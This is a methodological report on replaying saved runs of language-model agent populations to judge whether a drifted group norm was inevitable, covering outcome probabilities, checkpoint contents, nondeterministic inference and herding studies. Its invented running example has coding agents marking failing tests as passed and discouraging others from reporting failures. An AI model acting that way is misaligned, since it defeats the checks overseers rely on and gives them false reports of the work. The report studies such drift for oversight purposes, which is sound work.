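# Replaying Logged Runs of AI Agent Populations to Test Whether a Norm Was Inevitable

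## What does it mean to ask whether a norm was inevitable?

An agent population is a group of AI agents, each run by a language model, that read one another's messages and act over many rounds. These groups sometimes develop a norm, which is a pattern of behaviour that most members follow and expect others to follow. A norm has drifted if it departs from how the agents behaved at the start or from what the people who set them up intended. Anyone who discovers a drifted norm will want to know whether the group would have developed it anyway, or whether it depended on chance, a particular agent or one badly timed message.

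Investigators can study whether a norm was inevitable by replaying a run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything needed to restart it from a given moment. They rerun the population from there many times, with fresh randomness each time. The share of reruns that end in the same norm indicates how much was already settled at that moment. Investigators can also remove an agent or change a message before restarting, and see whether the share changes. Evolutionary biologists have argued about replaying history since the 1980s, and philosophers of biology have worked out distinctions that also apply to populations of AI agents.

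### One log, many possible histories

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, fixes the sequence of draws, so a new seed will often produce a different reply. When a setting called temperature is zero, the program should always choose the most likely token, but replies can still vary. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents playing social-deduction games, used a model that can answer the same prompt differently at temperature 0.

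An agent's memory is also text. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, stress that the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same while agents interact. The agents adapt through the text in their prompts, and a behaviour picked up in one setting may disappear when that text is gone. Typically, the system summarises each conversation and adds the summary to the agent's later prompts. An agent's chance turn of phrase can therefore last, because other agents read it, it enters their summaries, and it shifts the probabilities of what they write ten rounds later.

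The rest of this report uses an invented example. Twelve coding agents, all running on the same model, maintain a piece of software and share a message board for 40 rounds. Some of the software's tests fail intermittently, even when the code hasn't changed. The agents are instructed to report every failure. In round 6, agent 4 marks one of these tests as passed and posts that the failure is "known noise". Two others do the same in round 9. By round 25 most of the group does it, and an agent that still reports these failures gets a reply asking it to keep the board clear. At round 40, eleven of the twelve agents mark these tests as passed.

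Although the log of this run may be complete and accurate, it holds only one draw from each of thousands of probability distributions. A reader cannot tell from it how often the same twelve agents, started the same way, would have gone on reporting failures to the end. A reader can trace a plausible line from agent 4's post to the final state, but cannot tell whether the post had any effect, since the others might have reached the same habit without it. Ferrarotti and colleagues connect this to the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that one can never observe what would have happened otherwise. The problem is harder when agents interact, because a change to one spreads to the rest. With AI agents, researchers can partly address it by editing prompts and replaying interactions to approximate the missing histories.

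### The outcome probability

Write p(t) for the outcome probability at round t: the chance that a run continued from the state at the end of round t finishes with the norm in place. In the example,

p(t) = P(norm at round 40 | full state at the end of round t).

The state includes the agents' memories, the board, the code and anything else that affects what happens next. To estimate p(t), the investigator runs n control replays, which are continuations that change only the randomness, and calculates k/n, where k is the number that end in the norm. If 62 of 100 control replays from round 10 end with the agents passing failed tests, the estimate is 0.62, with a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points.

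The value depends heavily on t. T. Y. William Wong's *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability* gives an example in which two events lead to an outcome. The first event has a probability of 0.4. Given the first, the second has a probability of 0.3, and given both, the outcome has a probability of 0.6. At the outset, the chance of reaching the outcome by this route is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.072. After the first event it is 0.18, and after the second 0.6. Other routes to the outcome add their own probabilities, and two more in Wong's example raise the total at the outset to about 0.14. In the coding group, the events might be that some agent marks a failing test as passed and that others copy it. The norm could then be unlikely at round 0 and close to certain by round 30, so a claim that it was inevitable needs to specify the round at which it was inevitable.

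### Inevitable given what?

A claim of inevitability also has to specify the set of scenarios over which one asks whether the outcome recurs. Wong calls this set the modal range and argues that changing it changes the question. For an agent population, the investigator has to say what stays fixed (the model, the members, the rules, the outside events) and what varies.

Suppose the norm returns in 96 of 100 runs when only the sampling varies, but in 10 of 100 when a different model runs the agents. The norm is then robust to sampling luck, meaning that it recurs in most runs where only the sampling changes, but accidental with respect to the choice of model. These results are compatible. The first figure is useful to an engineer deciding whether to restart the same group in the hope of a better outcome, and the second to one choosing a model for the next project.

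Outside events are easy to overlook when designing replays. If a server fault in round 12 of the original run caused a burst of spurious test failures, the investigator can repeat the fault in round 12 of every replay or let it occur at random. Repeating it shows how the group responds to that fault, while randomizing it also includes the effect of chance on whether the fault occurs.

Even after the range is settled, no number of reruns can establish a probability of exactly 1. If all 100 replays end in the norm, the true probability could still be about 0.97. In practice, "inevitable" can only mean "very probable from this moment, within this range".

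### Gould's tape and Beatty's two questions

The best-known version of the question comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding the tape of life to the seas of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of Cambrian fossils, and letting it run again. If every replay strongly resembled the real course of events, then what happened "pretty much had to occur", as he wrote in a passage quoted in *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution*. Gould expected the replays to turn out differently. Most of the Burgess animals left no descendants, and he thought something like a lottery might have decided which ones did. One of the survivors was *Pikaia*, an early relative of the vertebrates, and if it had died out, humans might never have evolved.

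Gould sometimes described replaying the tape from an identical starting point, and sometimes described altering a small early event first. *Replaying Life's Tape* (Beatty, 2006) separates the two. In the unpredictability version, the same start can lead to different outcomes, while in the causal-dependence version, the outcome depends on what came before, so a different start leads to a different one. Beatty contrasts these with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip and whose position carries no trace of its past. Whales do carry a trace of their past, because although they have no legs, like fish, they keep the rudimentary pelvises of four-legged ancestors.

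Control replays test whether a norm was unpredictable. Edited replays, in which the investigator has removed or altered an agent, a message or a memory, test whether the norm causally depended on what was changed. The two tests can support different conclusions about inevitability. For example, the passed-tests norm might return in nearly every control replay from the end of round 6, which makes it look inevitable, but disappear from most replays in which the investigator deletes agent 4's post.

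Such a result would still leave open whether the norm was avoidable at the outset. Wong's objection to causal dependence is that an outcome can depend on an earlier event and still be inevitable, if that event was itself bound to happen. Perhaps some agent among the twelve was always going to write a post like agent 4's. Beatty, in a later essay also titled *Replaying Life's Tape*, makes a similar objection to altered starts. Rewinding to *Pikaia*'s survival and substituting its extinction shows what followed from the survival, but not whether the survival was luck. He advises rewinding further and replaying without changes. For the coding agents, that means going back to round 5, running control replays, and counting how many produce a post like agent 4's.

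Edits can still be useful despite Beatty's advice. He finds altered starts suspect partly because they require something like a miracle, but deleting a post from a saved file is routine. Plain reruns from round 5 would also differ in many ways at once, so they are poorly suited to isolating the effect of one post.

Philosophers also dispute whether unpredictability from an identical start requires real indeterminism in nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Macroevolution* reports that Beatty thinks it does, while Derek Turner has offered a reading that is neutral on the question. On Turner's reading, small physical causes may determine each toss of a coin, and about half the tosses in a long series will still be heads. This suits computers well, because a seed may determine every draw in a run, and p(t) is then a frequency across seeds.

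### Three designs

Biologists have tested Gould's thought experiment in the laboratory. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews experiments that evolve identical populations side by side, and others that restart a population from samples frozen at several points in its past, as Blount did with bacteria that had evolved the ability to feed on citrate. Researchers can run counterparts of both on agent populations, as well as a third kind of experiment that changes a single item in the saved state.

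| Design | Where it starts | What changes | What it estimates in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel runs | Round 0 | Randomness only | p(0), the chance of the norm before any post |
| Control replays | A checkpoint at round t | Randomness only | p(t), the chance given this run's history so far |
| Edited replays | The same checkpoint | Randomness and one agent, message or memory | How far the chance moves without, say, agent 4's post |

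An edited replay means little without unedited control replays from the same checkpoint. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* made this comparison on a small scale, using thirty games. It saved each game at the start of every in-game day, then replayed the day with one player's speech rewritten. It also replayed the day unedited to see how much the agents' decisions varied without the rewriting. The study measured individual decisions, not a norm, but the same comparison applies directly to norms.

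*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) gives another reason to start both arms from a common history. If the experimenters reran the whole system with one part broken, the agents earlier in the chain would write different reports, and those reports might be what changed the result. Sharing the history removes that possibility, though the model calls after the branching point can still differ. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) calls a run that starts from a frozen state with one declared change a "counterfactual fork". It warns that a fork alone does not prove causation and that the study still needs repeats and an account of what else might explain the difference. That paper uses "replay" only for reconstructing the recorded history exactly, whereas in this report a replay is always a new continuation.

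### Deciding what counts as the norm

All three designs need a rule for deciding whether a finished run ended in the norm. For the coding agents, a run might count if, over rounds 36 to 40, at least nine of the twelve agents each mark as passed at least 80% of the intermittently failing tests they encounter. The "expect others to follow" part needs its own measure, such as whether other agents object when one reports a failure.

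The investigator should define what counts as an established norm before looking at any reruns, because the cut-off can decide the answer. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, note that earlier research on artificial agents counted a norm as established at anything from 35% to 100% adoption. If the habit usually spreads to half the group in the replays, p(t) would be near 1 with a 35% threshold and near 0 with a 100% threshold. They also advise measuring actions, since an agent may apologise for a breach, promise to change, and carry on as before.

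Anagnou and Salge count a regularity as a norm only if the agents maintain it through their reactions to one another and if repeated runs under similar conditions can settle on different regularities. A pattern that comes out the same every time fails the second condition, so no norm could be inevitable under this definition. The condition fits customs such as which side of the road to drive on, but it is inconvenient for investigating drift because it makes the result of the reruns part of the definition of what is being studied. It also excludes the behavior of a group that always ends up hiding test failures, though such a group is at least as worrying as one that sometimes does. The broader definition given at the start allows a norm to be inevitable, so reruns can test whether it was.

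The answer also depends on how broadly the norm is described. Blount and colleagues find that evolution repeats itself more often when the outcome is defined broadly, by which gene changed rather than by the exact mutation. Likewise, "the agents stop reporting some failures" will recur at least as often as "the agents mark intermittent failures as passed and call them known noise". Either description may be the right one to test, but an investigator who chooses between them after seeing the replays can make the same run look inevitable or like a fluke.

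The last thing to fix is the baseline, because the choice of baseline can change the result substantially. In a study of simulated societies, *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave 1,238 agents value profiles drawn from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and had them discuss 15 topics in pairs, about six conversations each. They ran the simulation with three different models. Another model judged which values each agent expressed, and its judgments agreed only moderately with those of human raters. Measured against the values they had shown in their first two conversations, 1.9% to 6.4% of agents drifted under strict scoring and 0.8% to 2.4% under lenient scoring. Yet the share of agents with traditional, survival-oriented values rose from 10.3% to between 18% and 39%, depending on the model.

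The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Atif and colleagues measured each agent's drift from the values it first expressed, but they measured the population's shift from the profiles they had assigned. Under strict scoring, more than half the agents failed to express their assigned profile from the start. Even if every agent that drifted had moved into the traditional, survival-oriented group, drift would account for less than a quarter of that group's growth under any of the three models. Much of the apparent shift was therefore present before the agents had much influence on one another. The outcome is also a distribution of values rather than a norm, since nothing in the study shows that agents expected others to conform.

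The coding group needs the same check. If several of the twelve agents were already passing failed tests in round 1, the group departed from its instructions before any agent had posted a message, and replays from later checkpoints would miss the origin of the habit.

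## What must be saved before a run can be replayed?

The coding group's message board holds what the twelve agents posted. To restart the group from round 10, an investigator also needs the agents' memories, the code as it stood then, and any messages that agents had received but not yet read. If the checkpoint lacks any of these, the investigator restarts a slightly different group and estimates the outcome probability for that group instead.

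### What a checkpoint holds

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, define an agent's state as its goal, conversation history, memory, available tools and environment. The environment includes files, databases, the clock and anything else the agent can observe. The context is only the text that the agent's software assembles from the state and passes to the model in one call. Saving every prompt is therefore not enough, because prompts omit any part of the state that the software had not yet included. A checkpoint of a population must contain the state of every agent and everything in transit between them.

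| What to save | What can go wrong in the coding group without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings such as temperature | A newer version may be less willing to pass a failing test |
| Prompts and tool descriptions | Agents may restart without the instruction to report every failure |
| Each agent's memories | Agents forget that they have already adopted the habit |
| Conversation state, including who has read what | Agents miss posts they would have copied, or answer old ones twice |
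| Unread notifications and pending actions | A request to keep the board clear never reaches its recipient |
| Turn order | A different agent meets the next failing test first |
| Code, files, tools, permissions and clock | Agents' memories no longer match the software in front of them |
| The program that runs the agents, with its rules for retries and timeouts | The same reply leads to a different action |
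| Outside inputs, such as human messages and server faults | The replays lack an event that influenced the original group |

Common tools save only part of this list. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) sorted twelve checkpoint systems by what they restore. Some restore the agent framework's records, such as conversations, memories and pending steps. Others restore the files the agents work on, or an entire operating system or virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A framework checkpoint leaves out the files and running programs, so using one to restore the coding group's round 10 could leave agents with round-10 memories working on round-40 code.

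Some systems also change the state on purpose when they branch a run. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a checkpoint includes messages and the model's pending actions, but branching from it discards those actions and removes expired or revoked permissions. This is sensible for security, but it means that an agent about to report a failure at the checkpoint may start the replay without that pending action.

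### Saving everything at the same moment

The code and the agents' memories must be saved at the same point in the run. If the saved code includes agent 7's latest change but its saved memory dates from just before, agent 7 may make the change again after the restart, or mistake its own work for someone else's. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training coding agents, avoids this by saving the file system and the agent's context together after every turn. It bans background processes and makes each command finish within the turn, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk. Successive checkpoints share their unchanged content, which keeps the storage small enough to save every turn of a long run. With twelve agents, the simplest time to save is the end of a round, when no agent is halfway through an action.

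A copy of the files does not cover outside services. If agent 2 emails a customer in round 11, restoring round 10 does not unsend the email. *ACRFence* (2026) found in experiments that restored agents issue different tool calls from the original ones, so the repeated calls are not caught by safeguards against duplicate requests. A hundred replays could therefore send the customer a hundred differently worded emails. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that records a compensating action for each remote change, such as deleting a record that the agent created, and carries out these actions when it rolls back. But a compensating action cannot undo an email that the customer has already read, so replays should normally use simulated copies of outside services.

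### Three things called replay

Engineers use the word "replay" for three procedures. In reconstruction, they rebuild the recorded history from the log without generating any new model output. In exact regeneration, they run the model again and try to reproduce every token. In a new continuation, they restore a saved state and let the agents carry on with fresh randomness.

Hydari and Iqbal's notation helps to separate regeneration from continuation. Let P(· | S) be the model's token probabilities in state S, and let D be the procedure that picks tokens from them. In a new continuation, the reply Y is a random draw:

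Y ~ D(P(· | S)).

Regeneration also fixes R, the state of the random-number generator. The reply is then a definite result, provided that the model, its input and the arithmetic are also the same:

Y = D(P(· | S), R).

Testing whether a norm was inevitable requires new continuations from a restored state. A hundred exact regenerations of the original run would all end the same way, even if that outcome had a probability of only 0.5. The restored state must give each outcome the same probability as the original state did. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains coding agents by comparing branches of a run, states this requirement precisely. It calls an environment forkable if any fixed sequence of actions has the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original.

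Reconstruction can supply a checkpoint when nobody saved one. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studied single agents handling refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. To restore the moment before a given step, its program repeats all the agent's earlier actions from the start and checks that every response from the shop matches the log byte for byte. This works because the shop is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same responses. Regeneration is useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a log was altered, or keeping the same random draws after an edit to test what would have happened in that particular run.

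### Why the same seed can give different text

Exact regeneration is hard because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds many numbers to score each possible next token, and adding them in a different order can change the scores slightly.

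On a shared server, the order of a model's arithmetic depends on other people's requests. The server processes several requests together in a batch, and its arithmetic routines divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that this is the main reason hosted models give varying answers, because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies", in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The company found that a typical pass through a model contains no step where the unpredictable finishing order of parallel processors would matter, although many engineers had blamed that for the variation. *DiFR* (2025) describes another cause in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. The choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch.

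Usually the slight change in scores has no visible effect. At temperature zero, it matters only if two tokens are almost tied for the highest score. At higher temperatures with a fixed seed, it matters if the random draw falls very close to the boundary between two tokens. But once one token differs, it can affect every later token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports a test of thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's service, in which outputs diverged at a small number of token positions.

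Even rare divergences add up in a population. Suppose the twelve coding agents each write one reply per round, for a total of 480, and each reply has a 1% chance of differing from the original when rerun. All 480 replies would then match the original less than 1% of the time.

Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, encountered this problem while studying opinion change among agents rather than norm drift. A connection error stopped a 64-agent run in the fifth of its twelve rounds. Itkin reran it from the beginning with the same model, prompts and seeds, but the rerun differed from the original even in the part that the original had completed. The model was installed locally, so avoiding commercial servers does not guarantee an identical rerun.

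Itkin therefore replaced the whole run with the rerun's 768 replies. Attaching the rerun's later rounds to the original's earlier ones would have joined the agents' later replies to messages they had never read. Continuing from a checkpoint avoids this problem because the restored agents carry on from the original messages.

Engineers can now make a model's output repeatable, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and obtained identical output in 1,000 runs of a small open model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this reduces throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second, by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

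Batch-independent routines slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs repeatable output. In one *LLM-42* (2026) example, a server handling eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second, but only about 415 when one of the eleven had to be repeatable. *LLM-42* proposes generating text the fast way, checking it, and redoing whatever fails the check, so that the slowdown falls mainly on the requests that need repeatable output. Even batch-independent routines guarantee identical output only on the same model, software and hardware.

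Estimating p(t) requires the same token probabilities, but not identical text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats numerical variation as a shift in those probabilities and suggests that it may also affect performance above temperature zero. Shifts that vary with server load were part of the original group's conditions, so a lasting difference is more serious. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites evidence that the same open model performs differently at different providers, perhaps because they format prompts or compress the model's weights differently. Moving the coding group to a new provider could therefore change p(t) even if the checkpoint is perfect.

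### Why run replays in which nothing is edited?

Control replays estimate p(t) directly, and they also provide the baseline for edited replays. Canale and Soulis call their version a "paired placebo". They asked models to find the decisive mistake in a failed run and propose one replacement action. To score a proposal, they restored the run, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue five times. They did the same with the agent's own action, also five times, and took the difference:

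effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

Without the subtraction, we would credit a diagnosis with successes that the agent would have had anyway on a second try, and with any effect of the restart itself.

Canale and Soulis's preparatory work also shows how little one can learn from a single run. They took 65 successful runs and 78 failures, counting a failure only if the agent had failed at least two of three attempts at the task. They replayed each run five times from the step before its first irreversible action, such as a refund, without changing anything. Of the successful runs, 24 succeeded in fewer than four of the five replays. Of the failures, 16 succeeded in at least two. Canale and Soulis dropped these 40 runs because their benchmark needs stable outcomes. An investigator asking whether a norm was inevitable should keep such runs, because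 their outcomes still depended heavily on chance at the restart point.

More replays reduce random error but do not correct a faulty restoration. Suppose the true outcome probability at round 10 is 0.62, but the checkpoint has lost some unread complaints about clutter on the board, and without them the probability is 0.50. With 100 replays, the investigator would get about 0.50, give or take 0.10. With 10,000, the margin would shrink to 0.01, but the estimate would still be about 0.50. Li and colleagues likewise warn that averaging several continuations in their own method does not remove systematic replay bias.

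Comparing edited replays with control replays helps only if the fault affects both equally, and it may not. The lost complaints might matter a lot when agent 4's "known noise" post is on the board and hardly at all when the investigator has deleted it. A direct test is to run the group 100 times from start to finish, and another 100 times with a save and restore at round 10. If restoring changes nothing, the two sets should end with the norm in place about equally often.

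### People, web pages and random faults

Engineers often try to make the environment deterministic before they replay runs. Li and colleagues ran the known correct solution to each programming task three times, with different seeds and test orders, and kept the task only if the results agreed. This filter removed 6.8% of the candidate tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another. It would be a mistake to use it for the coding group, because it would remove the intermittently failing tests that the norm is about. Those failures should normally stay random in the replays.

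A replay that departs from the original run may need inputs that were never saved. Li and colleagues store a fixed copy of the software packages that agents can install, and for some tasks they also record web requests and the responses. If a later request doesn't match any on record, they treat it as an error and exclude the task. Excluding replays this way is risky in a study of norms. The replays that request new pages are likely to be those that have departed furthest from the original, so dropping them would make the norm look more inevitable than it was.

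Recorded human replies have a similar problem. If a human maintainer wrote "Thanks, the board is much easier to read now" in round 15 of the original run, the same message would make no sense in a replay where the agents are still reporting every failure, and it might push them towards the norm anyway. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* advises against using recorded human behaviour to infer how people would have responded to something they never saw.

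The alternative is to simulate the maintainer, either with fixed rules or with another language model. A simulated maintainer can react to the new history, but its builder has to decide how patient or strict it is. A language model playing the maintainer may also share the agents' biases, particularly if it belongs to the same model family. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* recommends repeating the comparison with a second kind of simulated person and reporting whether the conclusion changes. The paper does not measure how often it does.

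The investigator can reasonably treat inputs differently depending on whether the agents could have influenced them. A power cut does not depend on the agents, so the investigator can treat it like the server fault described earlier. A maintainer's praise depends on what the agents do, so repeating it word for word holds constant something that should vary between runs. Physical surroundings are even harder to replay, because nobody can restore a warehouse to its exact earlier state for each of a hundred runs.

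### Logs that cannot support a replay

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) lists six preconditions for replaying an agent's decision under altered conditions. The record must identify the exact model version and contain the full input to the decision, including tools and relevant memory. It must give the seed or sampling settings, or at least state how much the output may vary. It must also include what was visible to any monitoring system and which permissions and policies applied. The environment and the effects of tools must be described well enough to recreate them.

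Every trace that Solozobov scored fell short. But the sample contained only two public records of agents at work, one log from a test with a mock model, and a few invented examples, and the released program checks only some of the six preconditions. We therefore can't tell from this result how many logs in general would support a replay. The preconditions are also written for single decisions, and replaying a population requires the further items in the table above, such as unread notifications and turn order.

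Even careful logging cannot guarantee that a run on a hosted model can be replayed, because the provider may update the model without changing its name, or retire it. Itkin points out that others can still repeat the analysis using archived replies, but they need the original model and settings to generate new ones. Replaying the run on a successor model instead tests whether the norm would also arise in a group that runs on that model. Investigators who expect to need replays can avoid this problem by using open models and keeping a copy of the weights.

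A log may also miss some of the ways agents influence one another. For example, agent 4 could have written "known noise" in a code comment as well as on the board. A copy of the files would preserve the comment, but a log of the board would not. An investigator who relied on that log and deleted agent 4's post would unknowingly leave the same message in the code, and might conclude that the message had no effect. Solozobov quotes Nian and colleagues, who found that records of handoffs between agents are often missing or incomplete.

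The saved records have the largest gaps on platforms where the agents belong to many operators. The platform may have every public post, but each operator holds its own agents' prompts, memories and model settings, and may have no reason to share them. Without the operators' cooperation, an investigator can only build imitations of the missing agents from their posts, and the quality of the replays then depends on how good those imitations are.

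Tampering is harder to notice than a gap, because a replay starts from whatever the log contains. If someone deletes agent 4's post from the record before the investigator rebuilds round 10, every control replay will start without it. The replays may agree closely with one another even though they all start from a history that never took place. Nian and colleagues observe that logs seldom have protection against silent changes. One safeguard is to store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, where neither the agents nor their operators can alter it. A hash reveals later changes but cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. Repeating the recorded actions, as Canale and Soulis do, can expose altered tool results but not altered messages from agents. If the model, software and hardware are still available, an investigator can check a message by using deterministic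 inference to regenerate it from its logged input and comparing the text.

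## Do populations that start alike end up alike?

Parallel runs start at round 0, when there is no history to restore, so they avoid most of the problems of missing or altered records. For the coding group, they can be used to estimate p(0), the chance at round 0 that the norm will emerge.

Researchers have run groups of language-model agents in parallel since at least 2024, though rarely to study a norm that has drifted. They have mostly measured song recommendations, contacts between agents and committee votes. None of these is a habit that agents expect of one another, so we cannot use the results to estimate how often such habits form. The results do show how much populations that start alike can differ by the end, and that the size of the difference depends on which part of the final state one compares.

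### The Music Lab, with people and with agents

These experiments are modeled on a 2006 study of people, Salganik, Dodds and Watts's *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, which offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between worlds at the end could come only from who happened to join each one and what those people happened to choose.

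The researchers measured each song's appeal by the choices of people who saw no download counts. Appealing songs rarely did badly in the eight worlds and unappealing ones rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, which made the counts harder to ignore, success became more unequal and harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues point out that participants within one world agree more when they can see each other's choices, so the winners look predictable in retrospect. A single log of the coding group is misleading in the same way.

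Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, rebuilt the experiment with language-model agents. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model would have seen them in training, and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. The agents acted one after another, and each could see how many recommendations the songs had already received from earlier agents in the same world.

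Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 worlds for each of 13 models, with 168,480 agents in all. In one world per model, 1,440 agents saw no counts, and the results measure each song's appeal to that model. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each and showed the counts beside the titles. Eight of them listed the songs in random order, which the study calls weak influence. The other eight listed the most recommended songs first, which it calls strong influence.

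Both studies measure unpredictability by comparing worlds in pairs. Let m_j(i) be song i's share of all the recommendations in world j. For each song, the researchers take the difference between its shares in two worlds, ignoring the sign, and average this over every pair of worlds:

u(i) = average over all pairs j, k of |m_j(i) − m_k(i)|.

A song's unpredictability, u(i), is the average difference in its share of recommendations between pairs of worlds. For example, if a song gets 10%, 4% and 1% of the recommendations in three worlds, the differences are 6, 9 and 3 percentage points, so u(i) is 6 points. With eight worlds, the average is over 28 pairs. The overall unpredictability, U, is the average of u(i) over the 48 songs.

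Some difference between worlds would arise even if no agent influenced another. To measure it, Hashemi and colleagues randomly split the 1,440 independent agents into two halves of 720, compared the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. The difference was close to zero for every model. Visible counts raised unpredictability in all 13 models. Under weak influence, every model was more unpredictable than the human participants. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more predictable than people. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The eight non-reasoning models averaged more than twice the human level of unpredictability under both conditions.

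The comparison with people is loose, since the people listened to different songs and downloaded them, whereas the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Comparisons among the 13 models are more reliable because they all did the same task. Models with higher scores on a general ability index tended to be less unpredictable relative to their own baseline, with rank correlations of about −0.7 under both conditions. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks like this one to decline as models improve. They add that their agents could not talk, had no incentive to agree and faced no penalty for dissent, and that herding might increase if such pressures were added to harder tasks.

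Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 did not make the non-reasoning models' worlds more alike overall. Letting each agent examine twelve songs instead of four reduced unpredictability, though the main patterns remained. Having each agent in the coding group check more for itself may therefore do more to make the group's behavior consistent than making the agents' replies less random.

The formula also works for a norm. If each run scores 1 when it ends in the norm and 0 otherwise, u is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, and its expected value is 2p(1 − p), where p is the outcome probability. When p = 0.62, about 47% of pairs are expected to disagree. But the expected value of u is 0.18 whether p is 0.1 or 0.9, so investigators should report p itself.

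Unpredictability is also separate from how far a group moves from what its members would do alone. Hashemi and colleagues measured that movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. On average, it was about nine times as large for the models as for people under weak influence, and four times as large under strong influence. In principle, agents could abandon their independent preferences in the same direction in every world, which would give a large divergence and no unpredictability. Similarly, if the coding group developed a habit every time that no agent has when working alone, that norm would be inevitable even though it had drifted from what the agents do alone.

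### How much the first agents settle

To find out how early each world's winners emerged, Hashemi and colleagues correlated the songs' shares among the first 30 agents, about 4% of a world, with their shares among all later agents. They then compared this correlation with the one between a song's success in the influence worlds and its appeal to independent agents.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
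|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models (average) | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Non-reasoning models (average) | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents were a better predictor than appeal for all 13 models. Under weak influence, this held for every model except GPT-5. People followed the early choices more closely than appeal only when the list was ordered by popularity.

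These correlations do not prove that early choices caused later ones. A song that appeals to a model will do well among both the first 30 agents and the rest, even if they all ignore the counts. For GPT-5, where both correlations are high, much of the agreement between early and late agents may come from shared taste. Shared taste doesn't explain the agreement for Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, because appeal hardly predicted success there, while the early ranking predicted it almost perfectly.

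A stronger test is to tamper with the early counts. Salganik and Watts (2008) did this with 12,207 people in *Leading the Herd astray* by reversing the popularity ranking of the songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the most appealing songs eventually recovered, according to Hashemi and colleagues' summary of the experiment.

Recovery of this kind is called self-correction. Hashemi and colleagues looked for it without intervening, by dividing the recommendations in each world into an earlier and a later half and comparing each half with the songs' appeal. In the human data, the later half matched appeal better in 15 of 16 worlds. The average rank correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. In the model data, some worlds moved towards appeal and others away from it, and the average change under strong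 influence was close to zero. The more capable models herded less but did not reliably correct themselves.

Hashemi and colleagues caution that correction might still come in a longer run. The same could happen in the coding group, whose outcome probability refers to round 40. If the agents gradually rediscover that ignoring failures causes trouble, a norm that is nearly certain at round 40 could be rare at round 400. Parallel runs that stop at round 40 would not reveal this change, so an investigator should let at least a few continue.

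### Stable totals, changing winners

Visible counts made success more unequal in nearly every population that Hashemi and colleagues tested. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song has the entire share. Averaged over the models, the coefficient rose from 0.446 without counts to 0.706 under weak influence and 0.794 under strong influence. A few songs therefore regularly come to dominate, but which songs do so is much less consistent. Two worlds can have the same Gini coefficient while favouring entirely different songs.

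*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in a population much closer to the coding group, because its agents talk and remember. The study placed fifty agents in a simulated social world with a public feed, private messages and group chats. All fifty ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and each had its own persona and wrote its own memory. They had no task and could contact anyone or no one. The study ran this world ten times, for about 700 hours in total, starting each time from the same set of personas, memories and schedules. It fixed no seeds, so the runs differed only through sampling and the timing differences that followed from it.

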